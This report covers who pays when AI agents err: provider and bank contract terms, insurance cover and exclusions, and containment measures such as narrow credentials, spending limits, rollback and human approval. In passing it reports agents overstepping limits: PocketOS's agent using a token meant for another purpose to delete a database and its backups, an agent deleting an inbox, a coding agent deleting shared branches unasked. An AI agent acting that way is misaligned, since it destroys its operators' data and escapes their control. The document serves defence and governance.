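A warranty is a promise about a product, for example that a shop's agent can't issue refunds above a limit the shop has set. If the promise is false, the shop can claim compensation. A disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the contract, typically by stating that the product is supplied "as is". A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other, however large the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider makes a particular kind of claim against it.

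Providers promise little about what an agent will do. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* discusses how UK law applies to a customer support agent that issues refunds. The law implies a promise that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill, which many contracts replace with "good industry practice". That practice might include starting with tightly restricted agents and documenting known limitations. Both standards concern how the supplier built the agent, so a careful supplier has kept its promise even if the agent refunds the wrong order. Suppliers usually refuse to guarantee that the agent will act correctly. A customer that doesn't negotiate hard therefore bears the loss when an agent approves the wrong payment or misprices a product, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026).

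An injured outsider never agreed to these clauses, so they don't limit her claim. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, writes that allocations between a business and its vendor "do not bind consumers or regulators". If a shop's agent leaks a customer's address, she can sue the shop for her whole loss. She can also sue the provider if she can prove it was negligent. The cap only limits what the shop can recover from the provider. Legislation can also override these clauses. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) makes this point about the American right to cancel an order after a mistake.

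### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer businesses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use its Claude models, have no separate clause on what agents do. They define "Outputs" as responses that the service generates, and make the customer responsible for checking that these are suitable before using them. A customer can check a draft letter this way, but not a refund that the agent has already paid. The customer is also "responsible for all activity under its account", which probably covers the refund. Anthropic's consumer terms are more explicit. They make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems.

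Anthropic's commercial terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the harm. A company in PocketOS's position that had bought directly from Anthropic would struggle to claim anything for a deleted database.

Liability limits are much lower for services still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for beta services at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity. Providers often release new agent features as previews, so a company could pay for a large subscription and still recover at most $1,000 if one of those features causes a loss.

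Anthropic's ordinary indemnity covers claims that its service or outputs violate someone's intellectual property. If an agent copies a competitor's photograph into a brochure, Anthropic may have to defend the customer, subject to several exceptions. The indemnity doesn't apply if the agent sends a patient's file to a stranger.

The customer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so this duty has no upper limit. An agent works with the customer's data nearly all the time, so Anthropic could argue that many claims about an agent are "related to" that data. A court might not read the phrase that broadly, but a customer with bargaining power should ask for narrower wording.

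OpenAI's terms are broadly similar. Reworked reports that OpenAI supplies its services "as is", and that the major providers exclude indirect losses and typically cap damages at 12 months' fees. Under its *Service Terms*, OpenAI indemnifies large business customers against claims that their use of its outputs infringes someone's rights. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes exceptions in OpenAI's business terms for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct.

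Anthropic's terms contain no such exception. But California law governs them for customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a company can't use a contract to limit its liability for wilfully injuring the other party.

A company that buys an agent from a smaller firm should also look at that firm's own contract. Loyal Agents notes that a provider that builds on another company's model can accept duties towards its customers that the model developer refuses. The value of that promise depends on how much the firm itself can pay, since it will probably recover very little from the developer.

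### "Solely responsible"

Under Meta's new Commercial Terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, business customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and the resulting content, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Dickinson Wright warned in November that one of the biggest AI builders now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, a description that fits Meta.

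The clause is less relevant to office agents than the warning suggests. Meta's Commercial Terms govern advertisements, business pages and WhatsApp Business accounts. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), which relies on reporting by Adweek, says the AI features include tools that translate an advertisement, add links to it or generate new images. Advertisers were already responsible for what such tools produced, but the earlier wording was written for tools they had chosen to use. The new clause also covers features that Meta itself switches on. Meta told Adweek that it was moving its existing AI advertising terms into the main document, but that doesn't explain why the clause now covers more. At least one agency pulled running advertisements to remove changes it hadn't asked for.

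A business that objects can only stop using Meta's products commercially. National Law Review considers that unrealistic for most organisations.

Meta's separate terms for its Business Agents, which can answer customers on WhatsApp, are harsher and more relevant to companies that deploy agents. National Law Review reports that a business using these agents must indemnify Meta against claims arising from that use and cover lawyers' fees. If an agent misstates the refund policy, the business may have to compensate the customer and pay for Meta's defence.

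Banks have also started to write terms for their customers' agents. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that from 24 November, Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its mandate. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep proof, and remains liable until the bank hears of the withdrawal. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes JPMorgan Chase terms that make customers responsible for an agent even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". American law protects consumers against many unauthorised transfers whatever the bank's terms, but business accounts have much less protection. A company whose agent can log in to its bank could therefore find that both the agent's provider and the bank have disclaimed liability for the same payment.

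### A $3 million mistake

Suppose a payroll company pays $120,000 a year for an agent that files tax forms for its clients, which are small businesses. The agent has permission to file the forms. One month it uses the wrong tax code, and 1,500 clients each receive a $2,000 penalty, or $3 million in total. (The company, the figures and the insurance policy below are made up.)

Assume that the payroll company owes its clients the full amount, that the provider broke a warranty, and that the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. The insurance policy has a $100,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and a limit of $5 million. Leaving out legal costs, the loss divides like this:

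| | Provider | Insurer | Payroll company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $120,000 | none | $2,880,000 |
| Policy covers the mistake | $120,000 | $2,780,000 | $100,000 |
| Policy covers it, but with a limit of $1 million | $120,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,880,000 |
| Policy excludes losses caused by AI | $120,000 | $0 | $2,880,000 |

If the $5 million policy covers the mistake, the insurer first pays $2.9 million. It can then take over the payroll company's claim against the provider, but the cap still applies, so the insurer gets back only $120,000. In the table's figures for the lower limit, the payroll company is assumed to keep the provider's payment because insurance hasn't covered its whole loss.

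The provider pays 4% of the loss in every row. That is optimistic, because it pays nothing if it gave no warranty about filing forms correctly, or if a court treats the penalties as an indirect loss that the contract excludes. If the cap were negotiated up to five years' fees, the provider would pay $600,000, and an uninsured payroll company would still have to pay the remaining $2.4 million.

The clients bear some of the loss if the payroll company can't pay. If it has no insurance and only $500,000, they receive at most $620,000, including the provider's share, and lose at least $2.38 million between them. They could sue the provider directly, since its cap doesn't bind them, but they would have to prove that it was careless. If the provider's contract contains an indemnity like the one in Meta's agent terms, the provider could then seek reimbursement from the payroll company.

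The payroll company has a strong incentive to challenge the cap. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects customers to allege gross negligence when an agent makes a serious mistake, such as buying one chair 1,000 times when it should have bought 10 chairs. If the contract lifts the cap for gross negligence, proving it would raise the payroll company's claim from $120,000 to $3 million. Even a 5% chance of the extra $2.88 million is worth $144,000 on average, more than the capped claim itself, although legal costs could easily exceed that. Most such allegations will probably fail, because one bad filing or a runaway loop doesn't prove extreme carelessness. The allegation would be much stronger against a provider that knew about the fault and kept selling the agent.

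British customers can also challenge a disclaimer under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. EM Law (2026) explains that the Act requires disclaimers between businesses to be reasonable, and that vague ones may fail this test. Under Anthropic's terms, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the UK, so a British company that buys from Anthropic may not be able to rely on the test.

The payroll company could also have capped what it owes its own clients, who would then carry most of the loss. Businesses often accept such a cap, but a shop can't impose one on consumers as easily because consumer law restricts such clauses.

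### Which policy covers an agent's mistake?

Insurers wrote their standard policies before companies used agents, so cover depends on which older categories an agent's mistake fits. In one of Li's hypothetical accidents, an agent leaks its login details while using an outside service, which falls under cyber insurance. In another, two agents swap information about their owners' clients, and both cyber and professional cover could apply.

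Wordings vary, but the policies a company is likely to hold would usually treat the payroll mistake as follows:

| Policy | What it usually covers | The wrong tax code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, data leaks, sometimes failures of the company's own systems | Probably not covered, since nobody broke in and no data leaked |
| Professional liability (also called errors and omissions) | Clients' losses from mistakes in a service | Probably covered, unless the policy excludes AI |
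| General liability | Injuries, damage to physical property, and some other harms such as defamation | Not covered, because the clients lost only money |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that managers ran the company badly | Covered only if someone, such as a shareholder, sues the managers over it |

The payroll company's professional cover may apply to the tax forms, because filing them is a service it provides to clients. If the same agent pays one of the company's own suppliers twice, professional cover doesn't help, because the company has harmed no client. Crime insurance doesn't help either, because nobody stole anything. A cyber insurer would argue that the agent used its own login to do something it had permission to do. The company has to recover the money from the supplier or accept the loss.

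An agent that exceeds its permissions may be easier to insure than one that makes a mistake within them, because cyber policies often cover "unauthorised" use of a computer. PocketOS's agent used a token that the company had created for another purpose, and a policyholder could argue that this was unauthorised use. The insurer could answer that the term means use by intruders, not by the company's own software.

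Insurance against payment fraud may not cover losses from prompt injection, because policies often require a criminal to have deceived an employee, and an agent isn't an employee. A company that replaces the clerk who pays invoices with an agent should therefore ask its insurer to add agents to the policy's wording.

Many liability policies also exclude debts that a company owes only because it agreed to pay them, which can include indemnities. If a contract requires a shop to reimburse its provider's legal fees, the shop's insurer may refuse to pay them even when the policy covers the customer's original claim.

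### AI exclusions and special cover

Some insurers have decided to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. They define generative AI as systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition. The exclusions would make no difference to the payroll company, because its general liability policy doesn't cover purely financial losses. They would matter to a company whose agent emails a false accusation about somebody, since general liability policies often cover defamation.

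The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies. It excludes claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, the payroll company could lose its cover by replacing a clerk with an agent. It would pay its $100,000 deductible if the clerk picked the wrong tax code, but $2.88 million if the agent made the same mistake. The insurer might refuse to pay even if an employee had approved the form, because AI had still prepared it.

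In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. Approval doesn't add an exclusion to any particular policy, so a company that deploys agents has to check the amendments to its own policy, preferably before the renewal date.

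One of insurers' two main worries is that they can't easily price the risk. Li points out that agents leave sparse records and don't always behave the same way in the same situation, so it is hard to work out afterwards what happened. When an agent built with OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it wasn't straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

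The other worry is that thousands of companies use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not with one provider's mistake causing 10,000 losses at once. Fires and car crashes mostly happen independently, so an insurer can pay claims using premiums from customers who had no losses. If a faulty model update makes every payroll agent choose the wrong tax code in the same week, most customers will have losses at the same time, and premiums from the rest may not cover them.

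Other insurers see agents as a chance to sell new cover. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that expressly includes security failures caused by AI. The wording helps with break-ins and leaks, but not with ordinary mistakes, such as getting a tax code wrong.

Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy for AI errors in 2025 through insurers at Lloyd's of London. According to the Financial Times, it pays when a system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Under that condition, a $3 million error wouldn't be covered if the agent's error rate had stayed at 2%. A buyer should ask whether the policy covers a single expensive mistake or only a decline in performance.

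The reinsurer Munich Re has insured promises about AI performance since 2018. If a provider guarantees a certain accuracy and misses it, the insurance funds the compensation. This could make providers more willing to give warranties. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its insurance to an audit against its own standard for agents. Insurers may also require technical limits on an agent, such as a cap on payments, before they cover it.

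### Is it fair to leave the risk with the customer?

Providers have a good argument for disclaimers. The provider in the example charges $120,000 without knowing whether the customer will use the agent for newsletters or tax forms. The payroll company knows how it will use the agent, decides what the agent can access, and can buy insurance that suits its business. If each customer had a 1% chance a year of losing $3 million, covering those losses would cost the provider an average of $30,000 per customer. Adding that to the price would raise it by 25%, and customers that use the agent only for newsletters would be paying for other customers' tax penalties.

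Critics reply that the customer is least able to see why an agent fails. National Law Review makes this point about Meta, which builds and controls its model while the business using it bears the consequences. A deployer can test an agent but can't examine how its model was trained, and the provider may later change the model. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers if an update materially reduced functionality, but an update could make an agent take more risks without reducing its functionality.

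Caps also weaken the provider's incentive to fix faults. With the same made-up figures, the 1,000 customers suffer about ten losses a year, worth $30 million, and the provider owes at most 10 × $120,000 = $1.2 million. A $5 million improvement that halved these losses would save $15 million a year, but the provider would save at most $600,000 of that in compensation. The provider might still make the improvement to keep its customers, but that depends on customers finding out that the model was at fault, which they often can't.

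A sensible compromise would be for providers to warrant the parts of an agent that ordinary software controls. A provider can promise that a spending limit will hold, that the agent can't skip an approval step, and that the log is complete. It can test all three, and a customer can prove a failure without examining the model. The customer would still bear the cost of bad decisions the agent makes within the access it was granted. The provider's liability cap for failures of these controls should be several times the annual fee, because the customer relies on them to keep its losses small.

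The argument for disclaimers assumes that the customer chooses how to use the product, so it is weakest for tools that the provider turns on for the customer, as Meta does with some of its advertising features. An advertiser that never asked for an AI-generated image had no chance to test the tool or decide whether it was worth the risk.

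## What limits the damage of a wrong action?

Containment reduces the harm from an agent's mistake by limiting how far the effects spread, while contracts and insurance only determine who pays for the damage. A company can set up most containment measures without knowing what its agent will get wrong. If one measure fails to stop a mistake, another still may. The first measure is the credential, which the agent needs to attempt anything.

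### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Under the rule of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task needs. A refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds, but not to delete customer records. If its login can't delete them, neither the agent's misjudgement nor an outsider's prompt injection can cause it to do so.

An expiry date protects against access that everybody has forgotten. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired an hour after it was created, the agent couldn't have used it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends credentials that expire when the job is done. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, adds that a person shouldn't be able to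 give an agent more access than they have themselves.

One of IMDA's case studies comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential for that run only. It lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Specialised hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

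Maintaining the list of records takes work every month, and an employee missing from it presumably doesn't get paid until somebody adds their record. Payroll is also unusually predictable. A company can't easily list in advance what a research or coding agent will need, so such an agent would often have to stop and ask for more access.

### Separate test and live systems

Agents have deleted live data because they mistook it for a test copy. Clearer labels would help, but giving the test system its own network and logins is safer, because a command sent from there then can't reach the live system, whatever the agent assumes.

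Companies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI agents. In October 2011, the American trading firm Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster rehearsal. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), one trading desk was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

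Separation makes tests less realistic. An agent that handles fifty invented customers well may still fail with real ones, and a refund agent must eventually work on the live system. A company can at least start where mistakes do little harm. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, another of IMDA's case studies, introduced coding agents in October 2025 for its own staff only. The agents worked on less important systems and had no connection to outside tools.

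The agency later replaced some of its isolation software because it was too complex for developers to set up. It also let them run agents in sandboxes, where the agents could carry out some commands without asking permission each time. Isolation can make an agent more useful as well as safer, because mistakes inside a sandbox do little damage.

### Rules outside the model

IMDA advises companies to build limits into software instead of writing them into the agent's instructions, especially for riskier actions. The agent sends its request to ordinary code, which rejects any request that breaks the company's rules, even if the agent is following instructions in a customer's email.

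The system should check an agent's permissions on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using its old authorisations to reach customer accounts.

Fixed rules work best for things that software can easily measure. A shop's software could reject any refund larger than the price of the item. This would stop an agent that types an order number into the amount field, but not the $600 refund for a $60 kettle, because the customer had also bought a $600 coffee machine. To catch that mistake, the software would have to identify which item she was complaining about. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work better when a risk is hard to define in fixed rules, although they are less reliable.

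Somebody also has to maintain the rules. A strict rule may block refunds under a new promotion, while a loose rule that lets a coding agent run one harmless command might also allow that command with a second instruction attached.

### Limits on value and rate

Suppose a British shop's agent can refund at most £200 at a time and make at most 50 refunds an hour. The shop needs half an hour to notice that something is wrong and stop the agent. (These figures are made up.) The most it can lose before the stop is:

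value per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped

£200 × 50 × 0.5 = £5,000

This assumes that every refund is wrong and for the full £200. The shop doesn't have to know how often its agent makes mistakes, or whether a mistake or an attacker is to blame. Removing one limit at a time gives very different results:

| Limit removed | What could happen | Most the shop could lose |
|---|---|---|
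| None | 25 refunds of £200 | £5,000 |
| Value per refund | 25 refunds of any size | Everything in the account |
| Refunds per hour | One refund a second, or 3,600 an hour | £360,000 |
| Half-hour stop | The agent runs from 6pm on Friday until 9am on Monday, or 63 hours | £630,000 |

The maximum loss is the product of the three limits, so halving each of them cuts it to an eighth, or £625. But tighter limits delay genuine refunds. If few customers are owed more than £100, the shop can halve the value limit with little extra work for its employees. The rate limit causes almost no delay on a normal day, but after a product recall, refunding 500 customers would take ten hours.

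The £5,000 figure also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the payment system counts refunds by the clock hour, the agent can make 50 at 9.59 and another 50 at 10.00, paying out £20,000 in two minutes without breaking the limit. Spacing refunds at least 72 seconds apart would prevent this. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own limit, the maximum is £50,000. The payment system also has to enforce the limits itself.

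The shop can reasonably assume it would notice within half an hour if an agent suddenly paid everyone £200, but it would take much longer to notice an agent that overpays 2% of refunds by £60 each. If that agent makes 50 refunds an hour around the clock and nobody notices for 30 days, it makes 36,000 refunds, of which 720 are wrong, and the shop loses £43,200. No single hour looks unusual. Tighter limits would mostly delay honest customers' refunds, so the shop has to find these errors by checking a sample of refunds.

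### Where the formula fails

The formula needs a maximum value for each action, and a data leak may not have one. The agent can email the shop's whole customer list to a stranger in one action, so a limit of 50 actions an hour doesn't help. Stopping the agent afterward doesn't get the list back.

Counting people instead of pounds makes the formula useful again. If the agent can open only one customer's record per action and can take only 50 actions an hour, it can affect at most 25 customers in half an hour. This limit holds only if the agent cannot export the customer list in one action.

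Limiting how often an agent can act does not stop a single destructive command. PocketOS's agent needed only one request to make its deletion, so even a limit of one action an hour would have allowed it. The company has to withhold such commands from the agent, delay them or make them reversible.

A company can also end up owing much more than its agent spends. The payroll agent spends nothing to file a tax form, but a wrong one can bring a $2,000 penalty. A company should therefore set an action's value in the formula to the harm the action can cause, though it often has to guess how large that harm is.

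### Delaying and undoing actions

A delay gives the company a chance to cancel a wrong action before it takes effect. The shop could hold refunds for an hour, for example, and customers would hardly notice. But a delay helps only if a person or a program checks the action in the meantime.

After an action takes effect, the company may be able to reverse it, which restores the earlier state. If not, it may be able to compensate for some of the harm by taking a further action, although some actions can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

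| Action | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a record and keep the old version | Reverse it | Decisions that people made using the wrong record |
| Schedule an internal meeting | Reverse it | Some annoyance |
| Refund the wrong order | Compensate, by asking for the money back | The loss, if the customer refuses |
| Order too many parts | Compensate, by cancelling or reselling them | Fees, and any fall in price |
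| Send a confidential file to a stranger | Neither | The stranger's copy |

Companies can use this distinction to decide how much freedom to give an agent. Dayos, a company that sells AI agents, uses one for its own IT requests. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live software.

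Password resets aren't fully reversible, though Dayos counts them as such. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back an hour later, but can't take back the information the impostor read in the meantime. How reversible an action is depends on what other people do before the company notices the mistake.

### Research on rollback

Most software for undoing an agent's work borrows methods from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains one old method, the saga, which splits a long task into steps and pairs each step with an action that counteracts it. For example, a shop's software reserves a coffee machine, charges the customer's card and tries to book a courier. If the booking fails, the software refunds the card and then releases the machine.

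Researchers at Berkeley proposed an undo function for agents in 2024, in a system called GoEX. *SagaLLM* (2025) has a language model write the compensating actions in advance. *POLAR* (2026) points out that recovery then relies on logic written by a model. In STRATUS, another system that *POLAR* describes, an "undo agent" keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them if a change makes the situation worse.

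Undoing an action is harder than it sounds, for several reasons:

- Other agents may have acted since. Suppose one agent wrongly cuts the recorded stock from 100 to 90, and another then sells 20 units, which leaves 70. Restoring the old figure of 100 would erase a real sale, since the right answer is 80. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents working at the same time may need to coordinate their rollbacks.
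- Undoing requires permission too. An agent whose credential expired at noon can't reverse a mistake that somebody discovers at three. The company needs a separate account for repairs.
- A restart can repeat an action. If the software crashes after paying a refund but before recording it, the agent may pay again. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment system reject the duplicate.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, try to avoid the need for undo by holding actions back until the task is finished:

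1. The agent edits a copy of the company's files instead of the originals.
2. Emails and other messages to the outside go into an outbox, where they wait.
3. Cordon records which information the agent used to produce each file and message.
4. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
5. If the task passes, Cordon saves the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

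Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage, reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a chat message for colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they could leak the key.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent broke the rules every time. Cordon stopped all 45 violations in time, while defences they adapted from existing approaches stopped 14. The median time to roll back changes was about 4 milliseconds. Ordinary tasks took roughly a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, but that figure excludes the wait for people to approve actions.

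These are good results, but the researchers designed the system and adapted the competing defences themselves, and 45 tasks isn't many. Even if the tasks were a random sample of real work, a perfect score would be consistent with Cordon missing up to about 6% of violations. The outbox is also less suited to jobs where the agent needs a reply before it can continue. If the agent has to email a supplier and wait for an answer, the email must go out before the task is finished, and Cordon can't recall it.

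Few researchers have worked on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. None of them tested rollback of an agent's outside actions after its authority had lapsed. A company can't yet assume that the agent it buys can reliably undo its actions.

### Backups the agent can't reach

If an agent deletes or corrupts data despite these measures, the company needs a copy, which should require a login that the agent doesn't have and can't find. PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared along with its database.

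The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping agents from writing to their own logs, but its recommendations don't mention backups. The same precaution makes sense for backups, since an agent that can delete old files can also delete the only good copy.

A backup limits the loss to whatever changed since the last copy. If a shop copies its data at midnight and the agent deletes everything at 5pm, the shop loses 17 hours of orders. More frequent copies cost more to store. The shop should also keep some older copies, because if the agent has been entering wrong addresses for a month, the recent copies will contain them too. But old copies may contain personal data that the shop has promised to delete, so it can't keep them forever.

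A backup is useful only if someone can restore it. A company should practise restoring its backups before it needs to, and time how long it takes, since customers will have to wait during a real restore. Backups protect only the company's own data, and can't recover money or emails that an agent has already sent.

### A stop that also revokes access

Closing the agent's window may not stop its work. The agent may have scheduled tasks for later or started other agents, and its credentials may still be valid. Stopping it properly also means cancelling those credentials, so that payment systems and databases refuse any further requests made with them. This works even when the agent runs on a provider's servers, because the company controls the accounts the agent uses. Payments already in the queue need to be cancelled separately.

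People are too slow to stop some mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. IMDA suggests alerts for repeated tool calls or attempts at unauthorised access, with a pause for the more serious ones. In the refund example, an automatic stop after one minute instead of 30 would cut the maximum loss to about £170.

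Automatic stops also produce false alarms. An agent that halts whenever refunds rise will halt during a product recall, when the shop needs it most. A stop can also leave work half finished, with a customer's card charged and no order placed. An employee then has to finish it by hand, and IMDA warns that employees may no longer know how.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, ten months after its accident with test data, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The SEC's order describes the failure in detail:

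1. In late July, Knight installed new code on its eight order servers. A technician missed one of them. An old program named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on that server.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the program again.
3. From 8.01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them.
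4. After the market opened at 9.30, Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them.
5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute.

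Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated. Enforcing it might have prevented most of the damage, but no software did so. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limit or raise an alarm. Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the order software, so the software kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

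Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading. The penalty was for the missing controls, so the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone at Knight intended the trades. The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so it probably gave other firms less reason to improve their controls than the loss did.

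Knight's software wasn't an AI agent. It followed fixed instructions, and few office agents could act 1,500 times a second. The market access rule applies only to brokers, so an ordinary shop has no equivalent duty. But several of Knight's failures could easily happen with an agent, including an unenforced limit, unread warnings and a hasty repair that made things worse. The SEC also found that Knight had responded to its earlier accident by fixing only that exact problem, without reviewing its other controls.

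### What Singapore and Australia recommend

No general law specifies which of these measures an agent needs, but governments have started to publish advice. IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks companies to assess the risk of each use before they deploy an agent, considering what the agent can change and whether they could undo it. They should then restrict the agent's access, test it, introduce it gradually and monitor it. Larger changes, such as a new model, may need a fresh review. IMDA accepts that some risk will remain and lets each company decide how much to tolerate.

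The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, recommending that companies use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also say companies should consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. Until security practices mature, the agencies want companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the Directorate urged care again in July, after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

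The two documents conflict over cases like Terminal 3's payroll agent. IMDA presents it as an example of good controls, but payroll involves salaries and bank details, so it is hardly the kind of low-risk, non-sensitive task to which the Australian guidance would limit agents. The Australian guidance isn't entirely consistent, since it also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take.

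### Could the guidance define reasonable care?

Neither document is binding, and the Australian Signals Directorate says its guide isn't legal advice. But in a negligence case, official guidance is useful evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. In Britain, legislation lets courts consider a breach of the Highway Code when deciding who was at fault in an accident. Guidance on agents has no such status, but a claimant can still cite it in court and ask why the company ignored it.

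Probably hardly any company follows all of this advice, since the Australian guide alone contains well over a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them, but that is not a complete defence for a company that falls short. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry radios at the time, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

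Courts will probably give the most weight to measures that are cheap, specific and well established, such as spending limits, expiring credentials and separate test systems. A shop that let its agent pay unlimited refunds overnight would struggle to explain why it hadn't set a cap. It would have a much better excuse for lacking a system like Cordon, which researchers described only in June 2026. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is too broad to work as a legal test, because many ordinary uses would count as careless however well a company controlled them.

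Following the guidance would help a company defend itself, particularly if it kept records of its tests and limits. Ignoring the guidance wouldn't automatically make a company liable, because the claimant also has to show that the missing measure would have prevented the harm. If an agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, the lack of a cap on refunds wouldn't support the customer's claim, but the agent's unnecessary access to the customer list might.

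## Can people supervise agents, and who inside the company answers for them?

A spending cap stops an AI agent from paying too much, but not from paying the wrong person, so companies also have people check what agents do. If something goes wrong anyway, a court may ask who did the checking, and how.

### Before, during and after

A person can approve an agent's action before it happens, monitor the agent while it works, or review the results afterwards, and each of these checks catches different mistakes.

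| Check | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A single step that is plainly wrong, such as deleting a live database | Mistakes that don't show in the request |
| Monitoring during the work | An agent that is stuck, unusually busy or drifting away from its task | Anything that happens in seconds |
| Review afterwards | Small errors that repeat, such as a misread returns policy | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late for irreversible actions |

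Only approval can prevent an irreversible mistake, and it works only if the approver can see the mistake. If the shop's agent asked to refund $600 for a coffee machine, the manager would find that the customer and the order were real. She would learn that the broken item was a $60 kettle only if she read the customer's message. Showing her that message next to the request would probably help more than adding another approver.

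Anthropic gives an example, adapted from its internal incident log, of a mistake that a person approving an agent's actions would easily catch. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the agent could have settled this in seconds by asking.

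### How much people let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise agents. It covers millions of interactions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of individual actions that ran without approval could be quite different, because some sessions contain far more actions than others.

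Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Monitoring also wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

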